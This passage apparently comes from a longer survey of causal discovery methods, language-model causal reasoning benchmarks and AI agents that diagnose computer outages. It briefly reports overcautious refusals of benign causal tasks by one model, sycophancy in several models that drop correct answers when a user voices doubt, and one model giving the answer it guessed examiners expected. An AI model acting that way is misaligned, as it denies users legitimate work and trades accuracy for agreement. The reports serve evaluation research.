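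Simple rules based on knowledge of the system can perform as well as causal discovery algorithms. Guessing that the smaller river always flows into the larger scored 0.75 on the same groups of five stations. For stations along a single river, linking each station to the next larger one matched or beat every algorithm. The pretrained network also improved after further training on the Bavarian rivers, and then beat the best of the other methods on half of the sets of station groups from eastern Germany. In a computer system, a list of which services call one another could provide similar knowledge.

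To imitate a hidden common cause, the researchers removed stations above points where a river splits. Granger regression scored 0.71 on these groups of three stations, compared with 0.82 on groups of three in general. There were only 24 such groups, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Scores that count links also don't reflect how much each mistake matters. Suppose an algorithm makes only one mistake in the autoscaler's three-link graph, omitting the arrow from load to extra servers. An agent using this graph would see no reason to adjust for load, and would wrongly blame the extra servers for the errors. Butler and colleagues describe a stricter measure, the structural intervention distance, which counts the pairs of variables for which the graph gives the wrong effect of an intervention.

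### What goes wrong in real data

River flow is continuous and densely recorded. Telemetry also contains rare events, such as restarts and releases, which makes it more like the business data in this respect. *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) examined such data from 2,901 American companies over 31 quarters, covering 71 types of corporate action and 11 items from the companies' accounts. Annotators labelled 222 pairs of actions and items as direct effects and 429 as not direct.

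Before running any algorithm, the researchers measured how badly the data violated common requirements:

- Even after they capped extreme values, the top 1% of rows accounted for 27% to 76% of each item's sum of squares, so a few companies could dominate a regression.
- Five of the 11 items were hard to distinguish from random walks.
- Detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation four times in five took about 750 occurrences of an action, and 40 of the 71 actions were rarer than that.
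- The typical action shared its quarter with another action by the same company 89% of the time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

No discovery method beat cross-correlation. After a correction for some items responding to many more actions than others, cross-correlation had an AUROC of 0.64. The best discovery method, Granger regression, scored 0.58, though the uncertainty ranges overlap, and DYNOTEARS was at chance. PCMCI+, a version of PCMCI that also tests for links within the same interval, scored 0.55, but the researchers had to restrict it because the full algorithm was too slow.

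To tell direct effects from other associations, an algorithm must hold the right variables constant, and finding them is the hardest part. The researchers next supplied these variables from the annotators' graph. In theory, only the direct effects should then remain. Instead, for items such as income and cash flow, the AUROC within each action fell from 0.65 to 0.53. Across four ways of preparing the data, 64% to 83% of the detected associations that should have disappeared remained.

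Hidden common causes or mistakes in the annotators' graph could explain this. All three annotators agreed on only 95 of the 222 direct pairs, so the result is weaker evidence than the river test. Still, it suggests that a better search algorithm would not be enough on data like this. An agent does not need to know the true graph to check for rare events, extreme values and bundled changes before it runs an algorithm.

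### What a warning of a hidden cause is worth

Some algorithms flag pairs of variables that they infer to have a hidden common cause. An agent might decide not to act on a flagged pair and take the lack of a flag as reassurance. *FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) tested such flags by deliberately hiding variables. The paper introduces a pretrained network, also called FoundCause, that has a separate output for hidden common causes, and compares it with FCI and with CDFM, another pretrained network. All three methods treat the rows of a table as independent and ignore time order.

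The researchers hid a random 15% of the variables in each of 14 real or partly simulated datasets, and repeated this with different selections. Of the 37,074 remaining pairs, 698, or 1.9%, had a hidden common cause. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, recall is the share of confounded pairs that receive a flag, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Averaged over the datasets, the results were:

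| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCI | 6.5% | 12.7% | 0.064 |
| CDFM | 6.3% | 9.8% | 0.052 |
| FoundCause | 5.8% | 33.8% | 0.087 |

About six in 100 flagged pairs would have a hidden common cause. Flagging pairs at random would have given an average precision of 5.4%, though confounded pairs were much more common in some datasets than in others. A flag is therefore weak evidence of confounding. Unflagged pairs can still be confounded, since FoundCause missed two thirds of the confounded pairs and FCI missed seven in eight.

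The researchers also ran FoundCause and FCI on the complete tables, where all of these common causes were recorded. FoundCause flagged 19.0% of pairs, compared with 19.2% when the variables were hidden, and FCI flagged 5.0%, compared with 5.4%. If the flags detected hidden causes, most of them should have disappeared. At most, a flag indicates that two variables share a common cause. An agent cannot use it to determine whether that cause is missing or is already in the data, where the agent could adjust for it.

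FCI's flags were more useful when hidden causes were common. In five partly simulated networks, the researchers hid only variables with at least two direct effects, which left about 15% of pairs confounded. FCI's flags were right 48% of the time, compared with 19% for random flags, but FCI still found only 14% of the confounded pairs. Telemetry may resemble this case because it has many shared causes. However, three of the 14 datasets in the main test came from a microservice application, and no method scored an F1 above 0.034 on any of them.

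### Whether interventions in the data help

Biologists can switch off one gene at a time and measure how the activity of other genes changes. Such data should help an algorithm infer which genes affect which. The largest test, CausalBench, uses more than 200,000 measurements from cells with altered genes. *Livestock Multi‐Omics Integration* reviews CausalBench and reports that methods that used the interventions did not significantly outperform methods that used only observational data, although they had done so on synthetic data.

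The algorithms may be more at fault than the experiments. *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* found that methods designed for interventions reconstructed simulated networks well under good conditions, but several did worse with large networks or measurement noise. When the networks were large and the measurements noisy, simpler approaches did best, including one that compares a gene's average activity with and without the intervention. This approach does not separate direct from indirect effects, but an agent deciding whether to act often needs only the total effect.

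Scoring is also difficult because nobody has a complete and reliable map of how genes affect one another. Some measures count an indirect effect as a direct link, which could hide a real advantage. Other results conflict. In the gene data used in *dotears*, all the methods drew as many arrows in the wrong direction as in the right one. But *Voting-based integration algorithm improves causal network learning from interventional and observational data* describes a small reanalysis of protein signals in cells, where the algorithm found more of the known links when an intervention replaced one of two observational experiments.

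### Why synthetic benchmarks flatter the algorithms

In many simulations, variance tends to increase along causal paths because each variable inherits variation from its causes and adds its own noise. An algorithm can then recover much of the causal graph by sorting the variables by variance.

Suppose load has variance 1, and the length of a queue in the same interval equals load plus independent noise of variance 1. The queue's variance is 2. A score-based method compares how much variance each arrow leaves unexplained:

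- With load → queue, nothing explains load, which leaves 1, and the noise in the queue leaves another 1. The total is 2.
- With queue → load, nothing explains the queue, which leaves 2, and the queue explains half of load's variance, which leaves 0.5. The total is 2.5.

The method correctly picks the first arrow. If the dashboard instead shows the queue in tens of requests, the queue's variance is 0.02, the totals become 1.01 and 0.52, and the method picks the wrong arrow, though only the units have changed. Rescaling both streams to variance 1 makes the totals equal, so the method gives no answer.

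In *Composable Causality*, Ferdous and Gani (2026) measured this effect in their own simulations. Variance increased along 93% of the causal paths within an interval. DYNOTEARS achieved an F1 of 0.99, but a crude method that sorted the streams by variance and then ran regressions reached 0.93. After they rescaled every stream to the same variance, DYNOTEARS fell to 0.82 and the crude method to 0.81. A random ordering of the streams still scored 0.79, because time order alone determines the direction of most links. PCMCI, VARLiNGAM and Granger regression do not depend on the units, so their scores did not change.

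Synthetic data can also be too clean. Six of the eight discovery methods in the same study could not run on data with missing values, which are common in telemetry. Ferdous, Hossain and Gani (2025) write in *TimeGraph* that researchers sometimes tailor simulations to the strengths of their own method. Even without that intent, results vary with the simulator. The best network that Kougioulis and colleagues trained had an AUROC of 0.996 on one synthetic collection and 0.77 on another.

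Simulations still help show why a method fails, because researchers know the true graph and can change one property at a time. Ferdous and Gani defend them on these grounds and recommend combining them with tests on real data. Simulation results can also carry over to real data. When TCD-Arena ignored exact delays and tested only which data stream drives which, Granger regression was the most robust method, as it was on the rivers.

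### Narrowing the candidates for testing

Defenders of causal discovery reply that an algorithm only has to pick out the links worth testing by experiment, not find the true graph. *Joint estimation of causal effects from observational and intervention gene expression data* describes IDA, a method built for this purpose. IDA finds the graphs that fit the observational data equally well, calculates one gene's effect on another in each graph, and reports the range. An experimenter can begin with the genes whose effect is large in every graph. The ranges are valid only if there are no hidden common causes.

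The AUROC figures give some support to this reply. Suppose the scores of linked and unlinked pairs both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and an agent sets its threshold so that 10% of the unlinked pairs make the shortlist. The share of real links on the shortlist would then be:

| | Cross-correlation | Granger regression |
|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 31% | 46% |
| Company data | 22% | 16% |

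A random shortlist would include 10%. Both methods therefore narrow the search, but the causal method is better than plain correlation only on the rivers. Combining methods may help. In TCD-Arena, a weighted combination made 0.36 errors per true link, compared with 0.41 for the best single method, though its weights were trained on similar simulations.

A shortlist's usefulness depends on the number of candidates and how slow or risky each test is. If an alert has five real causes among 999 other streams, the better of the two methods on the rivers would produce a shortlist of about 100 streams containing two or three of the five. That helps if each test is quick and harmless, but an agent can't restart 100 services during an outage. The shortlist may also miss most of the real causes, so an agent whose tests all come back negative should widen the search before it concludes that the cause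 lies elsewhere.

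## What language models know and infer about causes

Causal discovery algorithms treat data streams as unnamed columns of numbers. An agent built on a language model can also read the streams' names, and its training text included manuals, textbooks and incident reports about similar systems. It may know that a full disk can stop a database without working this out from the data.

Tests of causal ability measure three things. Recall is knowing established causal relations, like the one between disks and databases. Graph reasoning is drawing correct conclusions from a given causal graph, such as which streams to adjust for. Inference from data is working out what causes what in a system that nobody has described. A model can be good at one and poor at another, so a high recall score is little evidence that an agent can diagnose an unfamiliar system.

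### The causal parrots argument

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argued that language models repeat causal knowledge but cannot infer it. By the causal hierarchy theorem, observations alone do not determine the effects of interventions, so training on more text should not help. Models still often answer causal questions correctly, and the proposed explanation is that text contains the results of other people's causal reasoning. For example, a table of altitudes and temperatures shows only a correlation, but an encyclopaedia states that going higher makes the air colder.

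Countries where people eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation of 0.79. National wealth probably explains both. These figures alone cannot rule out that chocolate produces laureates. But if a text describes the graph chocolate ← wealth → laureates, a reader can conclude that handing out chocolate would not produce more laureates. Zečević and colleagues call a process that generates such texts a "meta" structural causal model, because observing its output answers questions about interventions in another model.

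The argument runs as follows:

1. Without causal assumptions, observational data do not determine the effects of interventions.
2. Language models learn to predict text, and their design does not include equations for causal mechanisms.
3. Their training text contains many correct statements about causes.
4. When a model answers a causal question correctly, it does so only because the answer was in its training data and reproducing it reduced its training error.
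5. Language models therefore recite causal facts and do not infer them.

Most of the dispute is about step 4, which Zečević and colleagues present as a conjecture. They concede that two of the three things needed to prove it are infeasible or at least extremely difficult to check. One of those two is identifying the process that produced the causal statements in the training data.

Their experiments are inconclusive. They asked models questions such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. GPT-3 got 45% right, although answering "yes" every time would have scored 75%. GPT-4 got them all right, possibly because it had trained on an earlier version of the questions. But when the prompt included worked examples, GPT-4 also correctly answered all six questions about invented things such as "Quab" and "Blaong". It could not have memorised facts about these, though it could have learned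 the pattern of inference from text.

A fact recited from training text is as useful to an agent as one it inferred, if the fact is true of the system the agent is working with. The risk is that training text also contains false statements, and true ones that do not apply to that system.

### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a result that seems to point the other way. An agent that makes good decisions under enough different changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. The theorem has these premises:

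- The agent makes a decision whose payoff depends on variables in a causal graph.
- The decision does not affect those variables.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment, so the agent cannot succeed by always doing the same thing.
- The changes are interventions on the variables, including random mixtures of interventions, and the agent knows which change has occurred.
- The agent's decisions are optimal, or close to it, under all of these changes.

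For almost all environments that meet these conditions, an observer could use the agent's decisions alone to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities for the variables that affect the payoff. The reconstruction is exact if the agent is optimal and approximate if it is nearly optimal.

In the autoscaler example, suppose an agent decides whether to warn customers about errors, and a warning is worthwhile if the chance of errors is above 25%. If someone disables the autoscaler so that it never adds servers, errors occur in 30% of periods and the agent should warn. If someone always adds servers, errors occur in 22.5% of periods and the agent should not warn. An agent that relied on the observed rates of 14% without extra servers and 36.5% with them would get both decisions wrong.

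An observer can also work out the 30% from a good agent's decisions. With extra servers permanently off, the observer prevents all errors in a random share of periods and tells the agent how large the share is, but not which periods it covers. The agent should stop warning customers when the share reaches one sixth, because the chance of errors is then 5/6 × 30% = 25%. The observer sees where the agent switches and calculates

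P(E | do(A = 0)) = 0.25 / (5/6) = 0.30.

Other interventions reveal the rest of the model in the same way.

The theorem is compatible with the causal parrots argument because it does not restrict how the agent learned its causal model, which the agent could have done by reading. The theorem also does not remove the limits of observation, so an agent with only observational data and no causal assumptions still cannot reliably become this adaptable.

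It is an open question whether any particular language model meets the last premise. The theorem requires good decisions under a wide range of interventions, not just during normal operation, and testing every intervention on a real system would be impractical. Even if a model passed, the theorem would show only that its behaviour contains the same information as a causal graph, not that the model consults such a graph internally or could write one down.

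The premise that decisions do not affect the environment also excludes most repairs, such as restarting a server. A follow-up listed in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) extends the result to agents whose decisions affect the relevant variables. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result, that agents able to achieve many different multi-step goals must have learned to predict what their own actions do. This ability is closer to what a repair agent needs.

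### Reasoning from a stated causal graph

Corr2Cause, an early test, was designed to separate reasoning from recall. Models were told which of several lettered variables were correlated and which were independent, then had to judge whether a causal claim followed. A causal discovery algorithm can compute the exact answers. Models of the time did poorly, as Chang (2026) recounts in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, but they are now several generations old.

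CausalDS, the source of the irrigation scenario, is a better guide to recent models. Leban and colleagues create each problem as follows:

1. A program draws a causal graph, sometimes with hidden variables, and chooses an equation for each variable.
2. A language model names the variables and writes a story that describes the graph. An automatic audit compares the story with the graph.
3. The program generates data from the equations. In harder versions it replaces some variables with several noisy measurements and gives the true values for only a small sample of rows.
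4. The agent reads the story, analyses the data with code if necessary, and submits an answer. It has no internet access.
5. A program marks the answer against the hidden model. If the graph does not identify the effect, the correct answer is to abstain.

The stories and data are new, so an agent can't have memorised the answers. Leban and colleagues ran twelve agents three times each on two exams. The realistic exam has 100 tasks, in a mixture based partly on published causal studies. The hard exam has 200 tasks, with more difficult graphs and noisier measurements. Here are the average results for eight of the agents:

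| Model | Realistic exam: tasks passed | Realistic exam: correct decisions about abstaining | Hard exam: tasks passed | Hard exam: correct decisions about abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 95.8% | 90.4% | 99.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 60.4% | 65.2% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 72.5% | 69.0% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7% | 59.2% | 64.5% | 48.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5% | 48.0% | 83.9% | 83.0% |
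| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% | 45.8% | 73.0% | 67.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 52.1% | 85.4% | 84.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 66.7% | 34.4% | 64.0% | 48.6% |

The pass rates cover only tasks whose answers are either right or wrong. The abstention columns cover tasks where the agent should have abstained or did abstain. Each pass rate on the realistic exam is based on about 34 tasks and is uncertain by up to about 15 percentage points, so the ranking of the models below Astra is unreliable.

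Across all twelve models and 10,800 graded answers, only three failures came from misreading the causal graph in the story. The models differed much more in how well they judged whether the graph and data were enough to calculate an effect. On the realistic exam, most models were right at least 96% of the time when a definite answer existed, but many abstained in only about half the cases where they should have.

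The most common mistake was trusting an instrument too much. In the irrigation scenario, the subsidy can reveal the effect of irrigation only on fields where the subsidy changes the farmer's decision, but the question is about the average effect on all fields. The cloud provider's quota in the autoscaler example had the same limitation.

Astra and Gemini answered the irrigation question correctly in all three runs, while seven models were wrong every time. Kimi K2.6 worked out the difference between the two effects, then gave the wrong answer because it guessed that the examiners expected that answer. Claude Opus 4.8 assumed a linear relationship that is not in the story.

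Some models made the opposite mistake and abstained when they could have calculated the effect. They often did this on graphs like the earlier one for detailed logging, where front-door adjustment recovers the effect despite a hidden common cause. On 30 hard-exam problems with this kind of graph, the average pass rate was 40.8%, though Astra passed 86.7% and Fable 83.3%. Other models often identified the hidden common cause and then answered too quickly that the effect could not be calculated.

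Fable's low score on the realistic exam is partly due to safety refusals by its provider, which counted as failures. Fable also failed about half of the abstention tasks, so its pass rate would have been only about 78% even if it had passed every task with a definite answer. Refusals may account for some of the abstention failures too. Before building the hard exam, Leban and colleagues removed 67 of the 686 candidate scenes because Fable had refused them in a trial, so its much better result on that exam doesn't show that it would refuse less often in use.

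The agents were also overconfident in their numerical answers. Their 95% intervals for causal effects contained the true value only 39% of the time (79% with clean measurements and 29% with the noisiest). In 72% of the misses, the interval was centred close to the true value but typically needed to be 2.7 times as wide to contain it. This is the main reason Astra came fourth overall on the hard exam, behind GLM, Fable and DeepSeek, despite having the highest pass rate. An agent with intervals this narrow would act too often if it acted whenever an interval excluded zero.

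Running an agent several times can expose some mistakes, because the runs may disagree. Kimi K3 passed 82.4% of the right-or-wrong tasks on the realistic exam in at least one of three runs, but only 52.9% in all three. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that an answer is right. Across both exams, when a model made a reasoning error on a task at least once, it failed all three runs of that task 36% of the time.

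Since these models read the graph reliably, a harness could require the agent to write it down, then use a program to check whether the effect is identifiable. That should prevent many of the errors in both directions. However, every CausalDS story describes the true graph, so Astra's score is strong evidence that it can reason about a graph, but not that it can discover one. An engineer's description of a real system may be wrong or incomplete.

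### Drawing conclusions from data

*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten older models on datasets that can easily lead to a wrong conclusion. In one type, a drug appears to help patients overall, but separating them by age, the confounder, shows that it harms both the young and the old. In another, the way the sample was selected creates a correlation, as in the archive of full disks and expired certificates described earlier.

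The models either read the raw data directly or wrote code to analyse it. GPT-4o graded their answers on a scale from 0 to 100, and its grades were close to those of three statistics students on a sample of 150. On the confounding and selection problems, some of the scores were:

| Model | Reading the data | Running code |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 26 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20 | 37 |
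| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 | 47 |
| Mistral 7B | 17 | 5 |

Code let the stronger models compare subgroups accurately, but the weakest models often wrote code that failed. Calculation is most useful when the model has already identified which comparison to make, and code did not help with every kind of problem. On questions about the direction and structure of causal links, o4-mini's score fell from 37 to 27 with code, and its average over all six categories rose only from 41 to 43.

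Hints made a large difference for the same reason, though an agent investigating an outage usually gets none. The easiest version of the drug question includes the confounder's name and an instruction to adjust for it, while the hardest asks only whether the drug affects recovery. Across all the problems, o4-mini with code scored 57 on the easiest versions and 33 on the hardest.

Newer models would probably score higher, but other tests have gaps too. CauSciBench, which Acharya and colleagues released in 2025, includes analyses from published studies and textbooks as well as synthetic data. According to Leban and colleagues, it scores both the choice of method and the resulting estimate. Using published studies makes the problems more realistic, but a model may have been trained on those studies. Published studies also seldom address questions that their data cannot answer. In the empirical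 sources Leban and colleagues examined, 99.6% of the effects were identifiable, so an agent could do very well on similar problems without ever abstaining.

### When a user doubts the answer

An agent that reaches the right conclusion may still abandon it when someone objects. Chang tested this with 304 short scenarios in which a model had to judge whether an argument for an intervention was sound. In one version, the user argued for the flawed reasoning, which barely changed most models' answers. In another, the user waited for the model's answer and then expressed doubt without giving a reason, for example by writing "I suspect you are wrong, rethink".

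| Model | Correct at first | Correct at the end | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62% | 87% | 21% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 85% | 13% | 65% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98% | 62% | 38% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97% | 27% | 75% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 82% | 21% | 76% | 5% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected all of its wrong answers, of which there were only about ten, but abandoned three quarters of its right ones. GPT-5.2 was far more selective about which answers it changed, but it still ended up slightly less accurate because it had many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. GPT-3.5 became more accurate because so many of its first answers were wrong. Asking an agent to think again as a safety check can therefore make its final answer worse if the agent is usually right and the doubt comes with no new evidence.

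Models can also be too sceptical. In a separate set of questions about whether a claimed causal link was justified, Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 60% of the 50 valid claims. A model like this would rarely act on a spurious correlation, but it would also leave many real faults unfixed.

Chang proposes having a judge model, which does not know the correct answer, check whether an answer follows from the agent's own reasoning or merely repeats the user's opinion. The procedure improved results on a set of counterfactual questions, though Chang did not test which part of it was responsible. By design, the judge accepts an answer that follows from a mistaken premise.

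### Familiar and unfamiliar systems

Background knowledge is most valuable where the data cannot decide between explanations. In the earlier example of two slow services, the records look the same whether service X drives service Y or a shared disk drives both. Suppose an agent has read about many similar systems and thinks that X is the cause with a probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. Bayes' rule gives

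odds after the data = odds before × P(data | X drives Y) / P(data | shared disk).

Both explanations predict the records equally well, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and more observation leaves the odds at 9 to 1. If those odds match how common each explanation is, the agent will be right about nine times in ten. But in a system where the disk is the cause, it will stay 90% sure of the wrong answer. It could correct this error by intervening. If it kept X slow for ten independent periods and Y was slow in only five of them, the probability that X drives Y would fall to about 5%.

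In familiar systems, this kind of knowledge can be more useful than an algorithm. According to Du and colleagues, Kıcıman and colleagues found in 2023 that language models given only variable names could infer causal relations more accurately than traditional statistical methods. Names often indicate which variable is the cause, which correlations frequently cannot show. Widely used software also behaves similarly at many companies, so manuals and other people's incident reports are a good guide to it.

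Language models are a poorer guide to causes in a company's own programs. A service named "cache" may once have held spare copies of data but now hold the only copy. An agent that relied on the name would wrongly conclude that it was safe to clear. Difficult incidents may also be less typical than those in the training text, because engineers tend to fix the familiar problems first or automate the response to them.

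Names can even override data that clearly contradicts them. Du and colleagues gave three models data on a drink called either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". In one version of the data the drink improved health, and in the other it harmed it. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial in all four cases, so there is no sign that it used the data either. The test is small and the models are old. In CausalDS, by contrast, results stayed stable when Leban and colleagues changed the stories and variable names but kept the underlying problem the same. Those stories state the causal graph, so models have less to infer from the names.

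An engineer can run a similar check by giving the agent the same telemetry under neutral labels such as "service 1". If the agent's conclusion changes, its original answer depended on the names. That answer may still be correct, since the names carry real information, but the engineer then knows to check whether they have their usual meaning in this system.

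## How well agents find the root cause of computer failures

An agent diagnosing an outage has to combine what it knows about similar systems with what it can infer from the telemetry, then decide which component caused it. Researchers can test this by deliberately breaking a computer system and checking whether the agent finds what they broke. Recent agents often do, but reported success rates range from about 20% to 100%, depending on the cases, the models and what counts as success.

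### Root causes, symptoms and bystanders

The root cause of a failure is the fault that started it. A symptom is a disturbance the root cause produces elsewhere. A bystander is a component that behaves unusually at the same time for an unrelated reason. If a slow database delays checkout, the database is the root cause and the delay is a symptom. Another machine that happens to start a backup in the same minute is a bystander, and the correlation between its backup and the delay is spurious.

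Engineers may never be sure what caused a real outage. Many tests therefore use faults that researchers inject deliberately while recording the telemetry. Injecting a fault is an intervention, so the researchers know the root cause in advance. In *Causely* (2026), a company's study of its own diagnosis software, the company's researchers put a defect into a payment service that made it reject every transaction. To isolate the defect's effects, they also ran the same application without it, with the same traffic and monitoring.

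Researchers can also reconstruct how a fault spread and compare that with the agent's explanation. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) starts from the record of which service the fault was injected into and when. It then looks for services whose telemetry became abnormal in that period, and connects them using a map of which services call one another or share hardware. The result is a causal graph from the root cause to the alert.

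When researchers inject a fault, they know what caused the failure, but the telemetry may not contain enough evidence for an agent to find it. Injected faults also tend to be simpler than real ones. For example, Microsoft's outage in November combined a dormant bug, missing capacity and a shift in traffic, so no single component caused it.

### Fifteen methods on the same 90 failures

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 methods on RCAtlas, a collection of 90 failures from eight public datasets. The failures occurred in systems including online shops, a bank and a telecoms network. The fault was in a service in 59 cases, in a pod (one running copy of a service) in 20, and in a machine in 11.

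Each method received the period of the incident, an earlier period without a fault, the telemetry from both, and a list of the system's components. It returned a ranked list of suspected root causes. The main score is the share of cases in which the top-ranked one was a root cause.

Three of the methods are simple harnesses that leave the investigation to the language model. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, writes and runs its own analysis programs. The SQL agent queries the telemetry as a database. The one-shot harness makes a single call to the model, giving it a summary of the metrics, logs, traces and events that changed. Five other methods are published agents whose designers scripted part of the investigation, and the remaining seven use statistics, fixed rules or causal inference without a language model. Here are the results for 11 of the 15, with random ranking for comparison:

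| Method | Type | All cases | Service faults | Pod faults | Machine faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Simple harness | 77.2% | 81.4% | 72.5% | 63.6% |
| SQL agent | Simple harness | 72.8% | 79.7% | 63.9% | 52.5% |
| One-shot | Simple harness | 65.3% | 72.5% | 52.8% | 49.5% |
| FoA | Scripted agent | 53.3% | 66.7% | 28.3% | 27.3% |
| RCAgent | Scripted agent | 49.3% | 59.3% | 28.3% | 33.3% |
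| RCA-Agent | Scripted agent | 43.3% | 48.6% | 30.0% | 39.4% |
| NSigma | Statistics | 38.9% | 33.9% | 55.0% | 36.4% |
| DecompRCA | Scripted agent | 28.5% | 31.6% | 28.3% | 12.1% |
| CIRCA | Causal inference | 17.8% | 16.9% | 10.0% | 36.4% |
| mABC | Scripted agent | 15.6% | 21.2% | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| RCD | Causal discovery | 5.9% | 5.1% | 3.3% | 15.2% |
| Random ranking | | 5.5% | 6.3% | 3.6% | 4.8% |

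The agents' figures are averages over mid-tier models: GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. Codex did not run on Haiku, and mABC did not run on DeepSeek.

Agents did better with stronger models. The first cause Codex named was a root cause in 87.0% of cases with GPT-6.1 Sol and 86.7% with GPT-6 Astra. With 90 cases, each figure has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The SQL agent with Sol was nearly as accurate and took about 45 seconds per case, fast enough to be useful during an outage.

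A stronger model also makes the answers more consistent. When Bi and colleagues ran Codex and the SQL agent three times with Luna, the agents got about a third of the cases right in some runs and wrong in others. With Sol, the stronger model, this happened in only 7% to 8% of cases.

Sol was 14 to 18 points more accurate than Luna, mostly because it interpreted the evidence better rather than collecting more. It queried 12% of the components in a typical system, compared with 16% to 21% for Luna, and examined the component that caused the failure in only a few more cases per hundred. Giving the same model more time to reason led it to query more components but raised accuracy by only two to four points.

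Scripting may have made the published agents less accurate. Their programs dictated between 10% and 100% of the calls to the model, while the simple harnesses dictated none. But the two groups also differ in other ways, and agents with less scripting were not consistently more accurate. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that scripting lowers accuracy. Testing this would require removing the script from one agent and leaving the rest of that agent unchanged.

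The comparison also put one agent, FoA, at a disadvantage. FoA normally receives an alert that includes the type of fault, which its program uses to choose a procedure. Bi and colleagues withheld the type because it would reveal part of the answer. With Luna, FoA then defaulted to a generic procedure in 69 of the 90 cases.

### The service that went silent

One case shows how a symptom can distract from its cause. A configuration fault left an inventory service's network address pointing to no running program. The shopping cart service could no longer reach inventory, and the cart's request failure rate rose from 1.7% to 32.5%. Inventory reported no errors, but its traffic fell from about 1,450 requests a minute to none.

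The SQL agent, running on Luna, found the cause in 31 queries:

1. It counted failed calls by service and found that the cart was failing.
2. It searched the logs for errors and found 1,291 lines in which inventory's address had refused the cart's connections.
3. It checked inventory's traffic and found that it had stopped.
4. It looked at inventory's own logs and its place in the system, then named it as the root cause.

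Codex compared every component before and during the fault, then examined the minutes around its start. Inventory served its last request at 01:59:22, and the cart's first refused connection came a second later. The one-shot harness made no queries, but its summary included the line about refused connections, which appeared 43 times before the fault and 609 times during it. The model cited that line and named inventory as the root cause.

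The other methods missed the evidence because of how they search. FoA's generic procedure has no step for reading logs, so it identified the cart as the root cause. The mABC agent follows failing calls through the system and stopped at the cart, because it can't trace a failure to a service that receives no calls. NSigma ranks metrics by how many standard deviations they rise above normal. Inventory's traffic had collapsed, so NSigma ranked it 372nd out of 373 metrics.

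The cart's log recorded which connection had failed, so the agents that succeeded did not have to infer the causal link from correlations alone. They still had to find that line among thousands of others and judge that a silent service mattered more than a failing one.

### Why causal discovery did no better than chance

RCD treats a failure as an intervention on an unknown component and uses causal discovery to identify that component. It scored 5.9%, barely above random ranking, and its answers omitted the root cause in 71 of 89 cases.

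The main reason is a shortage of data. Many of the datasets contain thousands of metrics but only about 15 readings of each from before the fault, and half of the metrics never change. With 15 independent readings, a pair of metrics needs a correlation above about 0.51 to pass a 5% significance test, before any correction for the number of pairs. Causal discovery also has to hold other metrics constant, which takes more data. The result is weak evidence of how RCD would do with weeks of telemetry, but an agent in an outage can't wait weeks to collect that much data from the faulty system.

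NSigma needs much less data because it examines each metric separately. On the 34 cases where a component ran short of a resource such as memory, it was right 62% of the time, about the same as the one-shot harness with Luna (65%). These faults show up directly in the faulty component's metrics. On 33 cases involving errors, outages, configuration faults or broken network connections, NSigma was right 15% of the time, compared with 67% for Codex and the SQL agent with Luna. The evidence for those faults is mostly in logs, traces and events.

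Agents can also find root causes from metrics alone. In the ten cases that had only metrics, the SQL agent averaged 95.6%. NSigma scored 80% on the same cases, so the cases were probably easy.

The agents had more trouble finding the root cause when the fault was in a shared machine. They mentioned the faulty machine in 85% to 90% of runs, but their wrong answers mostly blamed a program running on it. The machine is a common cause of trouble in all its programs, and the agents ranked one of its effects first even though the machine was usually not hidden from them.

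### What RCAtlas leaves out

The 87% applies to cases that passed screening by Bi and colleagues, who rejected more than a third of the 542 they examined. The most common reason, in 69 cases, was an abnormal period before the fault or another fault close by. In 56 cases, they found no evidence of the fault in the telemetry. They also rejected cases with incomplete data and most cases with several faults.

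These exclusions make the comparison fairer, since no method can find a cause that left no trace. But they also remove situations that an agent will meet in practice, such as a system still recovering from an earlier fault. That situation may have misled Gopal and Krishnan's agent.

The screening may also slightly favour language models. A case passed the evidence check if either an automatic test or Claude Sonnet 5.5 could detect signs of the fault, so some cases may be in the collection because a language model could detect those signs.

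Every case contained a fault, and every method knew roughly when it occurred, whereas an agent on duty has to decide for itself whether anything is wrong. Most of the systems were small. Guessing the cause in a typical case was about as hard as picking one component out of 29, while a large company may run thousands. All eight datasets are public, so the models may have seen some of the answers during training. Codex was instructed not to try to identify the source of a case, but that could not remove what it had already learned.

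### Finding every cause and nothing else

Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a far lower figure in *OpenRCA 2.0*, where 11 leading language models found the exact set of root causes in an average of 20.7% of 500 failures.

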